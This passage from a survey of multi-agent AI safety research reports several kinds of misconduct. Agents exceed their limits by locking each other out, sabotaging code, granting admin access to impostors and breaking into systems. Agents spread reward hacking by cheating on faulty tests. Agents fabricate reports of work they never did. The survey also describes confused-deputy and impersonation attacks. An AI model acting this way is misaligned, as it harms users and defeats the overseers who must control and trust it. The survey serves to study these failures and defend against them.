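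That protection fails if the agent can get a teammate to act for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. The second agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority. For example, the bug-fixing agent might ask the database agent to delete some "test orders" that are real. Neither agent would exceed its own technical rights. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

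*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They could use email and a chat service and run any command on their own machines, in some cases as administrator. Each agent had an owner but also followed most requests from other people that didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine. Another refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

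One researcher changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent detected that the account was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

A third attack reached other agents. An agent wrote a set of rules with a researcher, who kept the ability to edit them and later added new instructions. The agent refused these about half the time, but it eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. It removed people from the chat server, tried to make other agents shut down, and sent the rules to another agent without being asked.

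Other attacks failed. An agent rejected more than 14 attempts to make it produce or spread malicious content. Another refused to edit stored emails directly, although it was technically able to. Only the model's judgement prevented that edit, so an access restriction would have been safer. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They also let several people use one agent, against the agent software's security advice.

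### One backend, three languages

Agents can come into conflict without any attacker. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the job of migrating a Python backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, to another programming language. Each copy received a different target language. All three could change the server, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and classified how they ended:

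- Force: an agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights or disabling their accounts.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up and refused to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on at the end.

Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised some of their own code as harmless or as another agent's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

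The 98% figure counts only how episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a live web shop, even a short lockout could stop customers from placing orders.

A truce may also leave users with something they didn't ask for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ended the fighting with a performance contest between their programming languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The users had no say in whether performance should decide the matter. In one of these episodes, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In many of the other truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in.

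Robots competing for a corridor could only push forward or back off, and they shared a goal no matter which one won. That kind of contest cannot fully resolve the migration conflict, because a backend written in one language satisfies only one of the three users.

Anthropic did not vary the agents' permissions, so the experiment can't show how much sabotage narrower permissions would have prevented. The three agents in each episode were also copies of one model, and agents from different companies might find it harder to agree. Agents can also harm one another using ordinary controls. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents cancelled their teammates' jobs without consent.

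### Cheating that spreads

In the migration experiment, the agents treated one another as obstacles. Agents can also set a bad example for their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each programming problem included a test with a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could submit honest code, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test, which its instructions forbade.

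Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could see the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats an agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
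| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without seeing any example. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they saw an empty team record and were not told this. Some of the gap between 7% and 94% may therefore come from what agents learned about the grading rather than from their teammates' behaviour.

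Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer checked submissions, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats copied it. They could still see code that passed the faulty test. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted. In another test without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked in the team chat, but a note above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

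Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a single cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

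The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the other evidence comes from one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and all of it comes from programming problems with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### When honest work is scarce

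Cheating can also pass between different models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to manipulate the testing software, then showed the models' code to other agents. After seeing ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a forbidden trick in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Some of the weaker models may have avoided cheating only because they didn't understand the trick.

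Hu and colleagues also derive conditions under which cheating grows as agents learn from one another. Suppose each agent sees k passing examples, of which a small share x are cheats. It sees exactly one cheat with a probability of about kx, and θ is the chance that it then cheats successfully. If honest attempts pass with probability u, the share of cheats among the next round's passing examples is roughly:

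kθx / u

Cheating grows if kθ is larger than u. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a cheat, kθ is 0.5, so cheating dies out on tasks that honest agents solve 90% of the time but grows on tasks they solve 40% of the time. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' results for chains of agents. Honest solutions diluted the cheats in chains that worked on the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains that worked only on hard ones. Vaid's problems are an extreme case, because no honest solution could pass.

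Hu and colleagues found that agents assigning work could favour cheating agents without cheating themselves. A reputation system that relies on a faulty test has the same weakness, because it sends more work to agents that have learned to exploit the test.

### Constraints that get lost when work is divided

Teams can behave worse than single agents even when nobody has set an agent up to cheat. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared the two on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. Ten were based on cases where American regulators had taken action against a company, and asked for a consultant's proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. Another asked for software to recommend news articles, where false stories attracted more views, and the last asked for software to decide which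 hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

A language model scored the proposals on business value and adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how far teams scored above or below single agents, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Setting | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
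|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News recommendation | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis treatment | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in two settings but not in the third. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap with the GPT models they tested, so dividing work among agents doesn't always make them behave worse. Refusals explain part of the gap for Opus 4.1, since single agents refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. About 78% of the gap remained after excluding refusals. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

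Transcripts suggest two causes, though no experiment removed either one to measure its effect. First, when a manager divided the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical limits that the manager had left out of their instructions. Second, agents that raised concerns often had no effect. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored these agents' emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although its own algorithm was more balanced.

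Any team lead that divides up a job faces this problem. The lead of the web-shop project might know that the shop must not reveal customers' orders, but forget to tell the agent building the search service. Repeating such limits in every task should help. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the finished product against the user's whole request, because parts that each meet their own instructions can still combine into a product that doesn't meet the request.

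### Coordination that nobody authorised

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that coordinated when they should have been working separately. In July, during security tests with reduced safeguards, they communicated through an unauthorised message board, adopted goals from one another, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation.

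Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cautions that the agents probably found the message board only because they were already exploring ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced one another. Anderson also sees a difficult trade-off for developers, since training agents to cooperate may make them too ready to follow a group, while training them to resist manipulation may make them fight harder for their own goals and accept correction less readily. The negotiating skills that let agents end a turf war could also help them collude.

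### What research on faulty robots anticipates

Research on robot teams predicts some of these failures. A robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked did more damage than one that had shut down completely, because its teammates kept responding to it. Language model agents can similarly mislead one another by reporting work they haven't done. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it.

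Strobel and colleagues defended against false reports from Byzantine robots by discarding any estimate too far from the average. Anthropic tested a comparable problem with a listener agent that chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

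Discarding unusual reports works for robots that all measure the same floor, but it can discard a correct report when one member of a team has important information the others lack. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

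Robot research is a weaker guide to how team members learn bad behaviour from one another, because the robots' programs stayed the same. A healthy robot could get stuck near a faulty one, but it wouldn't copy a teammate that sent false reports. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent may therefore remove much of a teammate's bad influence, as long as the cheat is no longer in the shared files.

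Lockouts have only a loose parallel in the robot literature. In a simulation of Zakir and colleagues' swarm, malicious newcomers voted out honest robots. The newcomers could not change the voting rules, but an agent with administrator rights can. Robots that only measure floors or carry pucks can't become confused deputies, because they take no requests in ordinary language, and their designers didn't give them incompatible instructions.

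### Narrow and expiring permissions

Reid and colleagues set out several ways to limit what an agent can do with its own rights or somebody else's:

- An agent that delegates a task passes on only the rights the task needs, and never more than it has itself.
- The software checks authority at every sensitive action, because rights may have changed since the task began.
- Each agent has its own identity, linked to a named person, and does not borrow that person's password.
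- Agents stop automatically after a set time, and stopping a lead also stops every agent it started.

These measures come mainly from established security practice, and there is little direct evidence of how well they work in agent teams. They are also stricter than some current defaults. Claude Code, for example, gives teammates the lead's permissions by default.

Narrow rights would probably have prevented the lockouts in the migration experiment, since translating a program doesn't require disabling another agent's account. But the agents would still have been in conflict, because each legitimately needed to put a new version on the server, which replaced the others' versions. Setting permissions to expire is also only a partial solution. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, and a permission that expires too soon can interrupt useful work halfway through.

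### One owner per resource

Giving each resource one owner deals with the permissions that several agents would otherwise share. The web shop could use the following arrangement.

| Resource | Owner | What other agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | The billing agent, until its task ends | Read it and propose changes |
| Test database | Each agent, for its own copy | Nothing to another agent's copy |
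| Live server | A release program | Request a release |
| Accounts and access rights | A person | Nothing |

Under these rules, each of the three agents in the migration experiment would have had to ask the release program to replace the backend. The program could have held the second request and reported the conflict before an agent overwrote the live version.

The main evidence for single ownership comes from Anthropic's game-building swarms, where keeping to separate files was correlated with more merged work. That doesn't show that ownership would stop deliberate sabotage. Single ownership also slows down changes that involve several owners.

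The owner of a resource can itself become a confused deputy, since everyone who wants to use the resource has to ask it. The release program should therefore check that a named person approved the release, rather than rely on an agent's claim that someone did. A fixed program is safer than a language model here because nobody can persuade it to skip the check, though it can still have bugs or badly chosen rules.

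### A person to settle conflicting instructions

Permissions can't determine whether the web shop should use Rust or another language. If two users with equal authority have asked for different things, their agents should stop work on the disputed part and ask the users. Some agents in the migration experiment asked for a person to intervene, but often only after sabotaging one another. Software can detect the conflict earlier by recording who is changing each resource and pausing a second job that would replace the first.

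Reid and colleagues warn that human reviewers who face too many requests become tired, trust the system too much and start approving by reflex. Suppose 40 agents each ask one reviewer for approval three times an hour. The reviewer would have 30 seconds per request. If fixed rules handled the 90% of requests that were low-risk and easy to reverse, the reviewer would have five minutes for each of the rest. Reid and colleagues also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

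Reviewers also need the power to enforce their decisions. People repeatedly told the agents in AI Village that the contact list did not exist, but the agents kept searching for it until someone stepped in and stopped them. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, remove its access and undo its changes.

### Varied models

Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so adding a different model may help, as Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests. Anderson recommends that an AI monitor ideally come from a different model family than the agents it watches, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor.

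But different models can fail in the same way. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents in AI Village came from different companies and still treated the same nonexistent list as real. Hu and colleagues' small open models passed their tricks on to much stronger models from other families.

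Choosing which model to add is also hard. In Vaid's experiments, Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, which involved a different kind of cheating, the older Opus 4.7 often copied it and GPT-5.5 almost never did. The company that made a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will copy a cheat. A deployer would have to try the actual models on the kind of shortcut its own tests allow.

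Hu and colleagues found that separate models used as reviewers reduced the number of cheats in the delivered work but could also reject genuine solutions. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, because agents cannot tailor their answers to them in the same way. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also stop other agents from copying them, but Vaid did not test this.
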